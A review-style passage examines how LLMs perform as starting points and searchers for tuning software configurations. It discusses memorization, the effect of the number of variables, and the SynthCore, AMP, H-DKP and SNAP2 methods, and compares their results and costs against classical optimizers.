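Four rows are too few to show which variables separate the best rows from the rest only by chance, so the LLM has to rely on what it learned about the variables in training. If "memory limit" and "log file name" both separate the best rows from the rest, the names are a good reason to change the memory limit first. Hiding the names should therefore make an LLM's proposals worse, as it did in the LLAMBO experiments on hyperparameters.

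Bordt, Nori and colleagues (2024), in *Elephants Never Forget*, tested this on prediction instead of search. They showed GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 20 labelled rows from a table, then asked for the label of another row, such as whether a passenger survived the sinking of the Titanic. They presented each table in four ways: in its original form, with a few digits changed, with the columns reworded, and with the names replaced by X1, X2 and so on. The last version also rescaled the numbers and replaced categories with codes. These changes should make little difference to a conventional statistical method. GPT-4's accuracy on four of the tables was:

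| Table | Original | Digits changed | Columns reworded | Names and scales hidden |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Titanic passengers | 96% | 82% | 80% | 65% |
| Diabetes | 74% | 73% | 73% | 62% |
| Income, 2022 US survey | 78% | 78% | 77% | 57% |
| Intensive care patients | 69% | 71% | 71% | 55% |

On the two newer tables (bottom rows), accuracy hardly changed until the last version, which hid both the names and the scales. GPT-4's accuracy then fell by 16 to 20 percentage points. Because that version hid both at once, the experiment can't show how much of the loss came from the names alone.

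Memorization also contributed to the Titanic result. GPT-4 had memorized much of that table, so changing just a few digits lowered its score by 14 points. Bordt and colleagues tested for memorization by giving the model several consecutive rows from a random place in the file and asking for the next one. GPT-4 could reproduce all of two other well-known tables, Iris and Wine, but the researchers found no sign that it had memorized the newer tables.

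Memorization could also distort a search experiment, because an LLM that has memorized a table can propose its best row without knowing anything about the system. Two of the 49 *MOOT* tasks, on cars and wine quality, use well-known public data. Both are in the low or medium tier, so memorization would exaggerate how much better the LLM does on those tiers than on the high tier, but two tasks are too few to explain the whole difference. In their November paper, Srinivasan and Menzies acknowledge that the model may have seen material about some of the systems. Running the row-completion test on all 49 tables would be an easy way to check for memorized rows.

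### The training-data conjecture

Senthilkumar and Menzies suggested in their first warm-start paper that LLMs fail on tasks with many variables because the training data lacks good solutions. Programmers have published many working Python websites, but there are few public examples of well-configured cloud systems. XOMO, a software project simulator, has about two dozen parameters, usually with five levels each, giving more than 10<sup>16</sup> combinations. Many publications discuss these parameters, but Senthilkumar and Menzies know of none that identifies one combination as clearly better than the others.

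They also argue that an LLM can handle a rare task if it has few variables. This fits their results, but the conjecture is hard to test because many of the tasks with the most variables are also rare.

Knowing what each setting does is different from knowing how the settings interact. Five settings form 10 pairs, while 38 settings form 703. A manual may explain each setting but leave out most of the interactions.

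An expert review in the November 2026 paper partly supports this version. Specialists checked 61 claims that GPT-OSS-120B had made about eight tasks. They accepted 47, modified eight, rejected one and were unsure about five, so the model had plenty of sound general knowledge. But one typical claim was that more frequent changes to a project's requirements would raise its cost and leave teams idle more often. That gives the direction of one variable's effect, but not a good value for that variable or the other eight. On XOMO Flight, which has 23 variables, the specialist confirmed just two claims and was unsure about two more.

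Srinivasan and Menzies found that adding documentation to the prompt made results worse on tasks with many variables, which suggests that missing text is not the whole problem. In the high tier, the method with retrieved documents reached the top rank on nine of 17 tasks, compared with 13 for the plain prompt. They suggest that general documentation rarely explains how to set more than a dozen interacting parameters together. The useful knowledge may be missing from the manuals as well as from the model.

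A task can also become less familiar without gaining any variables. Redko and colleagues had LLMs write kernels, small programs that run on graphics processors, and compared them with kernels from MetaSchedule, a classical search program. The LLMs wrote in TVM IR, a language uncommon in public code. On the benchmark's usual input sizes, the LLMs and MetaSchedule performed about equally well. On much smaller, less common sizes, MetaSchedule produced the faster kernel in 65% to 71% of cases, depending on the LLM.

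A related test used CUDA, a more common language. The LLMs kept choosing the same few hardware settings regardless of input size, and three values accounted for up to 78% of the kernels for matrix multiplication. These choices made the kernels up to 1.76 times slower than the best ones. Telling the LLMs to pay attention to the input size had no measurable effect.

Redko and colleagues don't know what was in the models' training data, so they can't prove that unfamiliarity caused these failures. But their result shows that an LLM can lose its advantage even when the number of choices stays about the same.

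Prior knowledge probably matters more for a warm start than for a longer search. In *Greedy Is a Strong Default* (2026), the LLM's first round of proposals produced most of the improvement on every task. Later rounds added less, which the paper attributes to the LLM drawing all its proposals from the same prior knowledge. A single-prompt warm start has only that first round, so the LLM never sees how its suggestions performed and can't correct a mistaken idea.

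### Learning from numbers alone

Bordt and colleagues also ran a test in which prior knowledge could not help. They generated random numbers for each variable, multiplied them by hidden weights and labelled each example by whether the total was positive. The LLM saw 20 labelled examples and had to classify a new one.

When Bordt and colleagues tested GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 with two variables, the models did about as well as logistic regression and a program that copied the label of the nearest example. As variables were added, every method became less accurate, but accuracy fell faster for the two LLMs. With eight variables, GPT-4 needed 200 examples to match the nearest-example program, and it still did worse than logistic regression.

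This is good evidence that adding variables can itself reduce performance, because the subject, column names and table length could not affect the result. It also helps explain why giving an LLM more examples may achieve less than the false-lead calculation suggests. However, the test concerned classification, and newer models may learn more efficiently from numerical examples.

When LLMs search by numbers alone, they also tend to stay close to the best point found so far. Redko and colleagues showed three LLMs ten random points on a simple function of two variables, then asked for five more. Each LLM's next proposal was closer to the best earlier point than to any other. Asking the LLMs to act as Bayesian optimizers, which should also explore uncertain areas, did not change this. Staying close to the best point becomes riskier as variables are added, because a proposal that copies most of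 its settings can also copy bad ones, and a point with 38 settings can have more bad ones than a point with five.

This habit does not account for the whole decline on the BBOB test functions. The three LLMs explored an average of 26% of the space with two variables and 20% with five. But GPT-OSS-120B explored about 12% in both cases, and its wins against the classical method CMA-ES still fell from 23 to 11 out of 48. Forcing the LLMs to explore more widely, with a tree search that covered 79% of the space, did not improve their results on the five-variable functions.

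Some of the weakness with numbers disappears when an LLM can run code, as it did for Chen and colleagues' agent on the BBOB functions. Training can help too. *SemanticOpt* (2025) trained an LLM on records of Bayesian optimization runs, and it searched better than its base model. It had the best average result among the methods tested when it also received relevant information about the task, so knowledge of the variables was still useful after training.

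Senthilkumar and Menzies add that tables are hard for models trained mostly on text. This could be a serious problem for SynthCore, whose prompts include the settings of every unlabelled row in tables with up to 86,000 rows. The single-prompt start is much shorter, with prompt and reply together averaging 1,688 tokens in the November experiment, so the LLM is unlikely to have lost track of the table.

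### Rules that the LLM states and then breaks

An LLM may correctly state that a program should not run more threads than the computer has processor cores, then propose 64 threads for a machine with eight cores. Srinivasan and Menzies think such mistakes explain why asking GPT-OSS-120B to list the rules for a task before it proposed configurations did not help. The method reached the top rank on 36 of 49 tasks with or without the list.

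More variables usually mean more rules to follow. Suppose the LLM follows each rule 95% of the time and its mistakes are independent. A configuration with three rules will satisfy all of them 86% of the time, but one with 15 rules will do so only 46% of the time. The LLM also has to write four configurations in one reply, which gives it four chances to make a mistake.

Checking each configuration against the rules helped, most clearly in the high tier, as this explanation predicts. But Srinivasan and Menzies infer from the final scores that proposals broke rules, and don't report how many did. The check also gave the LLM a second look at each configuration, which might have improved the results even without a list of rules. Counting the violations before and after the check would show how much of the gain came from repairing them.

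### Scores from the wrong configuration

Nearest-row mapping may also make good suggestions look bad, because the gaps between recorded rows grow as variables are added.

To estimate the size of this effect, we can assume that every variable is a yes-or-no option and the recorded rows are spread at random. The table below shows how many options typically differ between a suggestion and its nearest row. The last column shows the chance that the nearest row matches the suggestion on four particular options, assuming that only those four affect the result.

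| Task | Recorded rows | Variables | Options that differ | Chance that all four important options match |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Project health | 10,000 | 5 | 0 | 100% |
| Apache web server | 192 | 9 | 1 | 56% |
| x264 video encoder | 1,152 | 16 | 2 | 55% |
| XOMO Flight | 10,000 | 23 | 3 | 55% |
| SQL database | 4,653 | 38 | 8 | 37% |

By this estimate, performance falls most between five and nine variables, then changes little up to 23 because the larger tables also have more rows. The LLM's results in the original experiment also fell most between the low and medium tiers. The match may be a coincidence, since many of the real settings have more than two values, which makes the gaps larger.

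Mapping an LLM's suggestion to the nearest row in a table can also improve the suggestion. If the table contains every valid configuration, a suggestion with no match must be invalid, and mapping replaces it with a similar valid one. The LLM is then credited with a configuration it did not propose.

Mapping can't distort suggestions enough to guarantee failure, because performance didn't fall for the single-prompt start in the November experiment, which used the same kind of mapping. In their expert study, Srinivasan and Menzies checked how far each suggestion was from its nearest row and asked the expert a different question if the distance was too large. They don't report these distances for the 49 tasks. Publishing them would let other researchers see whether the LLM does worse when its suggestions are far from any recorded row.

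### How many variables matter

A system with 38 options may be easy to tune if only three of them affect its speed. Three yes-or-no options have eight combinations, so 24 random measurements have a 96% chance of including the best one. If ten such options matter, the chance is about 2%. Irrelevant options don't change these odds for random sampling, but they can mislead methods that try to learn from the results, because each one may appear to affect speed by chance.

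An LLM that recognizes the names of the three important variables can ignore the other 35, so a task with 38 variables could be easier for it than an unfamiliar task with ten. Chen and colleagues' agent did benefit from knowing which variables mattered, although they also told it the local shape of the function.

The tiers can't separate these two numbers because they count every column in the table. Researchers could separate them by taking a task with five variables and adding columns that have no effect. If the nearest-row step ignored the new columns, any fall in performance would come from the LLM or the active learner having more variables to consider. Giving the new columns plausible names in one version and meaningless names in another would also show how much the LLM relies on names.

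Gaussian process models show that a large number of variables is not always fatal. These models need a *length-scale*, ℓ, which sets how far apart two configurations can be before their scores are nearly unrelated. With a common kernel, the correlation between configurations at distance *r* is exp(−*r*<sup>2</sup> ÷ 2ℓ<sup>2</sup>). If each of *d* variables runs from 0 to 1, the average squared distance between two random configurations is *d*/6, so they move apart as variables are added:

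| Variables | Average squared distance | Correlation at that distance, ℓ fixed at 0.5 | Correlation if ℓ grows with √*d* |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.33 | 0.51 | 0.51 |
| 11 | 1.83 | 0.03 | 0.51 |
| 38 | 6.33 | 0.000003 | 0.51 |

With a fixed length-scale and 38 variables, the model treats almost every untested configuration as unrelated to the measured ones, so it has no basis for choosing between them. If the length-scale grows with the square root of the number of variables, from 0.5 with two variables to about 2.2 with 38, the measurements still help predict the results of untested configurations. Using the longer scale means assuming that changing one setting usually has only a small effect, which is reasonable when many settings matter little. It works less well if one option has a sudden, large effect.

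In the original experiment, the best method in the high tier was a Gaussian process, which used at most 30 labels and no information about what the variables meant. Those tasks therefore contained patterns that a method could find from a few labels.

An LLM can also supply embeddings as input to a regression model, as in Kristiadi and colleagues' work on molecules. An embedding has the same length for five settings as for 38, but it may not preserve the differences that matter. In that study the LLM needed training on chemistry, which suggests that this approach also depends on what the model has already learned.

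## Ensembles, checking and a reversed order as remedies

In 2026, Tim Menzies and two colleagues at North Carolina State University published three ways to get better results from an LLM on software optimization tasks. SynthCore prompts the LLM many times and keeps the proposal with the best measured result. AMP-4 has the LLM check each proposal against a list of rules before anyone measures it. SNAP2 runs a classical learner first, then uses the LLM to finish the search. Each method needs extra LLM calls or extra measurements, so a fair test compares it with a method that needs little computation and uses the same number of labels.

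### SynthCore: many prompts, one winner

While they were trying other prompts, Senthilkumar and Menzies noticed that the LLM sometimes hit on the best row in the table. SynthCore tries to collect these lucky answers:

1. Measure some rows chosen at random.
2. Open a fresh LLM session. Show it the column names, the settings of the unmeasured rows, and a few measured rows marked "best" or "rest".
3. Ask for a configuration better than all of the examples, and measure the recorded row nearest to it.
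4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 with different examples. No session sees the results of another.
5. Return the configuration with the best measured scores.

This differs from *self-consistency*, in which a program asks an LLM the same question several times and takes the majority answer. Voting helps if most of the answers are right. In a configuration search, one good answer in twenty is enough, because measuring the answers identifies the good one. If each session has an independent 10% chance of finding an excellent row, twenty sessions have an 88% chance of finding at least one.

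Random sampling also improves with more draws, however, and each session uses up a measurement. SynthCore gives up the main advantage of active learning, because no session uses the results of earlier ones. It will do well only if the LLM's proposals are good enough to make up for that.

These are the shares of tasks on which the main methods reached the top rank in *From Brittle to Robust*:

| Method | Low | Medium | High |
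|---|---|---|---|
| SynthCore | 86% | 85% | 71% |
| Gaussian process, upper confidence bound | 43% | 77% | 68% |
| Exploit | 71% | 69% | 16% |
| TPE | 7% | 39% | 32% |

In the high tier, SynthCore led the Gaussian process by about half a task, which doesn't support Senthilkumar and Menzies' conclusion that their results show the "definitive superiority of LLMs" over established methods. The other methods' percentages in that tier fit a total of 19 tasks, so the Gaussian process reached the top rank on 13. SynthCore's 71% would be 13.5 tasks. It may be an average of two versions, since the paper mentions both 20 and 30 sessions.

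SynthCore's lead over the Gaussian process is much larger in the low tier, where SynthCore reached the top rank on 12 of 14 tasks and the Gaussian process did so on six. But the exploit rule reached the top rank on ten of the 14 without an LLM, and LLM starts already did well in that tier.

The single-prompt starting version is not in the same ranking, so the claim that many prompts beat one rests on comparing two sets of tables with different comparison systems and apparently different tasks. Between the two sets, the LLM's share of top ranks rises from 53% to 71% in the high tier and falls from 100% to 86% in the low tier.

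### How many labels SynthCore needs

Senthilkumar and Menzies report their main results at a budget of 20 labels and use 60% of it on random rows, which leaves eight labels for the LLM's proposals. But they also write that 20 or 30 sessions worked best, and 20 sessions plus the twelve random rows need at least 32 labels. Their own formula, which counts the examples in each prompt again, gives 112 labels with four examples per prompt. If SynthCore used more measurements than the Gaussian process, it would count as the worse method despite its lead of half a task.

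Two later papers ran SynthCore again, in different forms:

| Version | LLM sessions per run | Labels per run | Top rank |
|---|---|---|---|
| March 2026 | 20 or 30 | 20 stated, at least 32 needed | 71% of high-tier tasks |
| July 2026 | 1 call | 20 | 70% of 105 tasks |
| November 2026 | 3 | 26 on average | 47% of 49 tasks |

In the July paper, Srinivasan and Menzies describe SynthCore as a set of independent sessions, but their cost table lists a single LLM call per run. That version is hardly an ensemble, so its result shows little about whether repeated prompts help.

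The November test is more informative. Srinivasan and Menzies describe a full SynthCore run as 16 starting rows plus 15 sessions of four proposals each, or 76 measurement requests. They tested a version with only three sessions, SynthCore-28, against ten other methods. It was in the best group on 23 of 49 tasks and ranked ninth of the eleven methods. Its average Chebyshev distance was 0.2063, compared with 0.1953 for EZR and 0.2226 for random sampling.

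This shrank the method harshly, removing 48 of the 60 LLM proposals but none of the 16 starting rows, so little of the ensemble remained. A better test with 24 labels would have used four starting rows and 20 single-proposal sessions. The test also used GPT-OSS-120B instead of Gemini 1.5 Pro, and the paper gives no separate result for tasks with many variables. Still, the result contradicts one of Senthilkumar and Menzies's recommendations, that three to five sessions provide most of the benefit. They also write in the same paper that even ten were too few on most tasks.

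### AMP: having the LLM check its own proposals

Srinivasan and Menzies went back to a single set of four proposals and tried to improve it. Adaptive Multi-Stage Prompting (AMP) divides the work into steps:

1. *Analysis.* The LLM reads the column descriptions and four measured rows, then describes which settings seem to matter and how the objectives conflict.
2. *Rules.* It lists limits and dependencies that a sensible configuration should respect.
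3. *Proposals.* It writes two configurations that should do well and two that should do badly.
4. *Checking.* In a separate call for each configuration, it looks for broken rules and revises the settings if necessary.

AMP-2 uses only the analysis and the proposals, AMP-3 adds the rules, and AMP-4 uses all four steps. An active learner then chooses 16 more rows, for a total of 24 labels. The table shows how often each method reached the best group:

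| Method | All 49 | Low (15) | Medium (17) | High (17) | Average distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AMP-4 | 44 | 13 | 15 | 16 | 0.1862 |
| Single prompt | 36 | 11 | 12 | 13 | 0.1959 |
| AMP-2 | 36 | 11 | 12 | 13 | 0.1965 |
| AMP-3 | 36 | 10 | 14 | 12 | 0.1987 |
| EZR | 34 | 10 | 13 | 11 | 0.1953 |
| Scouting | 33 | 11 | 10 | 12 | 0.1956 |
| Retrieved documents | 33 | 12 | 12 | 9 | 0.1971 |
| Random sampling | 23 | 8 | 9 | 6 | 0.2226 |

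Analysing the task and listing its rules did not change the total, but checking each proposal raised it from 36 tasks to 44. If AMP-4 and the single prompt were equally good, a gap this large would arise by chance between 1% and 10% of the time, depending on which tasks each one missed. AMP-4's advantage over EZR in average distance is about a third of EZR's advantage over random sampling.

Srinivasan and Menzies also conclude that checking matters most on tasks with many variables, but the results don't show this. AMP-4 reached the best group on 16 of 17 such tasks, and the single prompt reached it on 13. AMP-4 led by two tasks in the low tier and by three in each of the others, so there is no sign that its benefit grows with the number of variables. A three-task lead in the high tier would also occur by chance at least a quarter of the time.

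The check may have helped mainly by turning deliberately poor configurations into good ones, rather than by correcting rule violations. It applies to all four proposals, including the two that are meant to do badly, and some of the LLM's rules may describe what usually works well. Changing a poor configuration to follow those rules could therefore give the search another promising point. Comparing the scores of the two kinds of proposal before and after the check would show whether this happened.

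### Adding data or documents to the prompt

The same study tested giving the LLM more information, a strategy Srinivasan and Menzies call the Hybrid Knowledge-Model Approach (HKMA). In the scouting version, TPE measures ten rows, and the LLM summarizes what the better ones have in common before making its proposals. Another version retrieves passages from manuals and research papers, and a third does both. Each of the three versions reached the best group on 33 tasks, three fewer than the plain prompt.

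Srinivasan and Menzies attribute the scouting result to the small budget, because TPE uses ten labels and leaves only six for the active learner after the LLM's turn. But TPE's ten labels are also part of a search. Scouting and the plain prompt both let a classical method choose 16 rows, and they differ mainly in when it chooses them. A better explanation may be that the LLM's summary added little to what the search could learn from the scores.

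### What changed between the plan and the study

Srinivasan and Menzies published their plan in February 2026, before the results. They later dropped the Gaussian process and the variable-ranking method, and they also changed what they measured. They had planned to score the best of the LLM's proposals, but in the November paper they scored the final configuration, after 16 further measurements. An engineer cares more about the final result, but it tests the proposals less directly, since a good search can recover from a poor start.

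The plan also required a successful method to rank above the single prompt by at least a small effect size. The single prompt shared the best group on 36 of the 49 tasks, where no method could rank above it. AMP-4 therefore ranked above it on at least 8 and at most 13 tasks. On most tasks, checking the proposals made no detectable difference.

### Having experts correct the rules

AMP-4 checks proposals against rules that the LLM wrote, and some of those may be wrong. In Human-in-the-Loop Domain Knowledge Prompting (H-DKP), a specialist corrects them:

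1. The LLM reads a description of the task and proposes up to ten claims about how the settings affect the results.
2. By email, the specialist accepts, rewrites or rejects each claim, or marks it as uncertain. Only accepted and rewritten claims become rules.
3. The LLM proposes configurations using those rules. The researchers look up the scores and ask the specialist one question per email, such as why a promising configuration did badly.
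4. After six to ten exchanges, the researchers freeze the rules. The LLM then uses them in 20 runs of 24 labels each.

The PostgreSQL database specialist rejected one claim outright, the LLM's suggestion to leave one safeguard against data corruption on when another was off. The specialist replied that this made no sense if the aim was to reduce the risk.

Nine specialists with 2 to 30 years of experience completed the study, which covered eight tasks. H-DKP was in the best group on seven tasks, as was EZR, which uses neither an LLM nor an expert. The single prompt was in the best group on six tasks and AMP-4 on five. However, H-DKP's median distance was lower than EZR's on seven tasks and equal on the eighth, which would be unlikely if the two were equally good.

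H-DKP also had access to extra measurements. To prepare questions for the specialists, the researchers looked up as many as 216 scores over the nine specialists' sessions, an average of 24 each, which is as many as a full run uses. The final prompts did not include these scores, but the specialists were explaining failures in the same table that the researchers later used for the test. EZR had no advance information from that table. A fairer comparison would give EZR 48 labels on the first run, although a team can reuse the specialists' rules in later runs without repeating the sessions.

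The extra look-ups can't explain all of H-DKP's advantage. On XOMO Flight, the researchers looked up at most six scores, but H-DKP still had the lowest median distance, at 0.1138, compared with 0.1172 for AMP-4 and 0.1231 for EZR. On POM3a, a simulation of software projects, two specialists working separately approved different sets of rules, but both sets led to a median distance of 0.1239, well below EZR's 0.1547. The exact wording of the rules may therefore matter little.

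AMP-4's poor result on the expert tasks came partly from a few bad runs. On two tasks its median was at least as good as those of EZR and the single prompt, but the bad runs raised its average and kept it out of the best group. Sorting the methods by median, as the February plan specified, might have changed those two results. The bad runs still matter to an engineer who plans to run the search only once.

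Experts can also help directly with the number of variables. In *Expert-Guided Bayesian Optimization for Sustainable Protein Design* (2026), an expert chooses which part of the space to search first, so the search doesn't need measurements to find out which variables matter. H-DKP leaves every variable open, so the two approaches could be combined.

### SNAP2: the classical learner goes first

In the original warm start, the LLM makes a few proposals and a classical learner does the rest. SNAP2 reverses this order. Srinivasan and Menzies built it from EZR and SNAP, a method in which the LLM chooses every point after a random start. SNAP2 works as follows:

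1. EZR chooses and measures ten rows.
2. The prompt lists these rows from worst to best, together with the permitted range of each setting.
3. The LLM proposes two better configurations, and the program measures the nearest unmeasured rows.
4. If a proposal is closer to a row that the program has already measured, the next prompt lists that row and asks for something different.
5. The program adds the new results to the list and returns to step 3 until it has used 20 labels.

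Unlike in a single-prompt start, the LLM sees the result of each pair before it proposes the next.

SNAP2 reached the top tier on 89 of 105 tasks. The table compares it with the methods that combine the same parts differently:

| First choices | Later choices | Top tier |
|---|---|---|
| EZR | EZR | 71% |
| EZR | LLM, with feedback | 85% |
| 4 random rows | LLM, with feedback | 75% |
| LLM, in one prompt | Active learner | 74% |
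| LLM, with feedback | EZR | not tested |

The top two rows of the table give the cleanest comparison because both methods start with EZR and differ only in the later choices. Letting the LLM choose the last ten rows raised the share of top-tier results by 14 percentage points, but the average improvement rose by less than three points.

Srinivasan and Menzies argue that SNAP2 succeeds because of the order of the two methods. Their experiment can't show this, because the LLM-first methods also differed from SNAP2 in making only one LLM call and giving the LLM no feedback. Testing the missing combination in the last row would show whether order is the cause. The scouting experiment is a reason to doubt that it is, since TPE also searched before the LLM there and it didn't help. However, the LLM made all its proposals at once in that experiment, so feedback may matter more than order.

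SNAP2 might also work better with a later handover. It stops the learner after ten labels, but according to *From Verification to Herding* (2026), another paper about EZR, the learner settles on the two or three most influential variables between 16 and 32 labels. Srinivasan and Menzies fixed the even split in advance and did not try others.

They thought of SNAP2 only after seeing how the other methods had done on the same 105 tasks. The method is too simple to have been fitted closely to those tasks, but it still needs a test on new ones. They also left out 22 of *MOOT*'s 127 tasks because at least one method ran out of time. If long tables or large numbers of variables caused the delays, the missing tasks may be the ones on which an LLM performs worst.

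Without a breakdown by number of variables, the results also can't show whether SNAP2 solves the problem above eleven variables.

### Evidence from other groups

No outside group appears to have repeated any of these three experiments. The papers share an author, a collection of tasks and the practice of replacing proposals with the nearest recorded row. The AMP and SNAP2 results also come from a single LLM, GPT-OSS-120B. A weakness in any of these shared elements could affect several of the results in the same way.

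Independent work suggests that the three remedy papers should have compared against stronger classical methods. In *When to Use Which?*, Jiang, Ye and colleagues (2026) tested eight classical methods on 22 software systems, with 30 runs each. One of them, FLASH, was the best or tied for best on at least 19 systems at every budget up to 500 measurements. FLASH uses a decision tree to predict scores and measures the configuration with the best prediction. Menzies helped to develop it, but none of the remedy papers includes it. They could not have used it unchanged in their comparisons, because Jiang and colleagues started it with 30 random measurements.

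Jiang and colleagues also found that the number of options was a poor guide to difficulty. The web server NGINX and the graphics program BATIK both have 11 options. FLASH did well on BATIK but took about 800 measurements to find the best configuration for NGINX, which has many mediocre configurations that no single change can improve. A greedy search gets stuck on these. The compiler LLVM has 16 options but almost no such configurations, so FLASH solved it quickly. Sorting tasks by their number of variables may therefore obscure which kind of task a remedy works on.

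The hyperparameter study by Ferreira and colleagues gives some support to a mixed search. They varied the LLM's share of the trials in Centaur, their hybrid of an LLM and CMA-ES, and measured scores where lower is better. With a 27-billion-parameter Qwen model, the best scores were between 0.9746 and 0.9763 when the LLM had 10% to 50% of the trials. At 80%, the score was 0.9902, much worse than CMA-ES alone, which scored 0.9785. SNAP2 gives the LLM half of the labels, which is within the range that worked. But these results come from one task with two or three repeats, and the LLM's trials were spread throughout the search instead of coming at the end.

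In one of Centaur's runs, CMA-ES suggested processing 61 examples at a time, and the LLM changed this to 64 because graphics processors work best with powers of two. The LLM also chose a more memory-efficient design for the model, and the trial gave the best result of the run so far. Over the whole run, however, the LLM supplied 32% of the trials and 25% of the improvements, so its proposals were no more likely to succeed than those of CMA-ES.

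Another outside test supports the use of LLMs when measurements are very scarce. In *FinHardBench* (2026), methods searched 432 hardware designs for the fastest one. Two LLMs found it in all five runs within 24 measurements. Simulated annealing, a classical method that sometimes accepts a worse design to avoid getting stuck, needed 48 measurements to do the same, and Bayesian optimization needed 96. The LLMs' advantage therefore disappeared once the classical methods were allowed more measurements. The test covered only one small design space, so it provides little evidence about tasks with dozens of variables.

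An LLM may also be more useful during a search than at its start. *LABO* (2026) combines cheap LLM predictions with real measurements. It kept some of its advantage over ordinary Bayesian optimization even when both used the same LLM-proposed starting points. It needed a larger share of real measurements on tasks with many variables, where the LLM was less certain.

### When the extra cost is worth paying

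The November and July papers give the following average costs for one run:

| Method | Labels | LLM calls | Tokens | Cost in US cents | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EZR | 20 or 24 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.04 seconds |
| Single prompt (November) | 24 | 1 | 1,688 | 0.03 | 2.4 seconds |
| SNAP2 | 20 | 5 | 19,000 | 0.39 | 111 seconds |
| SNAP | 20 | 8 | 26,000 | 0.76 | 158 seconds |
| AMP-4 | 24 | 7 | 25,567 | 0.54 | 210 seconds |

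The times exclude the measurements, and they depend heavily on the company that runs the model. The single prompt took 29.5 seconds in the July paper, twelve times as long as in November, with the same model and about the same number of tokens.

SynthCore can cost far more because its prompts are long. Senthilkumar and Menzies received quotes of $5,000 to $20,000 for running their experiments with DeepSeek-R1. With 49 tasks and 20 repeats, that is roughly $5 to $20 per run. Prices have changed, but a method that sends the whole table will still cost more than one that sends a summary.

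For the other methods, money hardly matters, and time matters only if measurements are quick. AMP-4's three and a half minutes are negligible if each measurement takes an hour, but if each takes ten seconds, EZR could make 21 more in that time, nearly doubling its measurement budget. None of the papers compares the methods at equal total time, so it isn't clear which would perform best.

Srinivasan and Menzies suggest running EZR first and calling the LLM only if the result looks uncertain. *Agentic Bayesian Optimization through Surrogate-Augmented Autoresearch* (2026) describes an agent that decides during the search when and how to combine the available methods, whereas most hybrids, including SNAP2, fix the LLM's role before the first measurement. Calling the LLM only when necessary would save most of its cost on easy tasks, but it requires a reliable way to recognize the hard ones, which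 Srinivasan and Menzies leave to future research.
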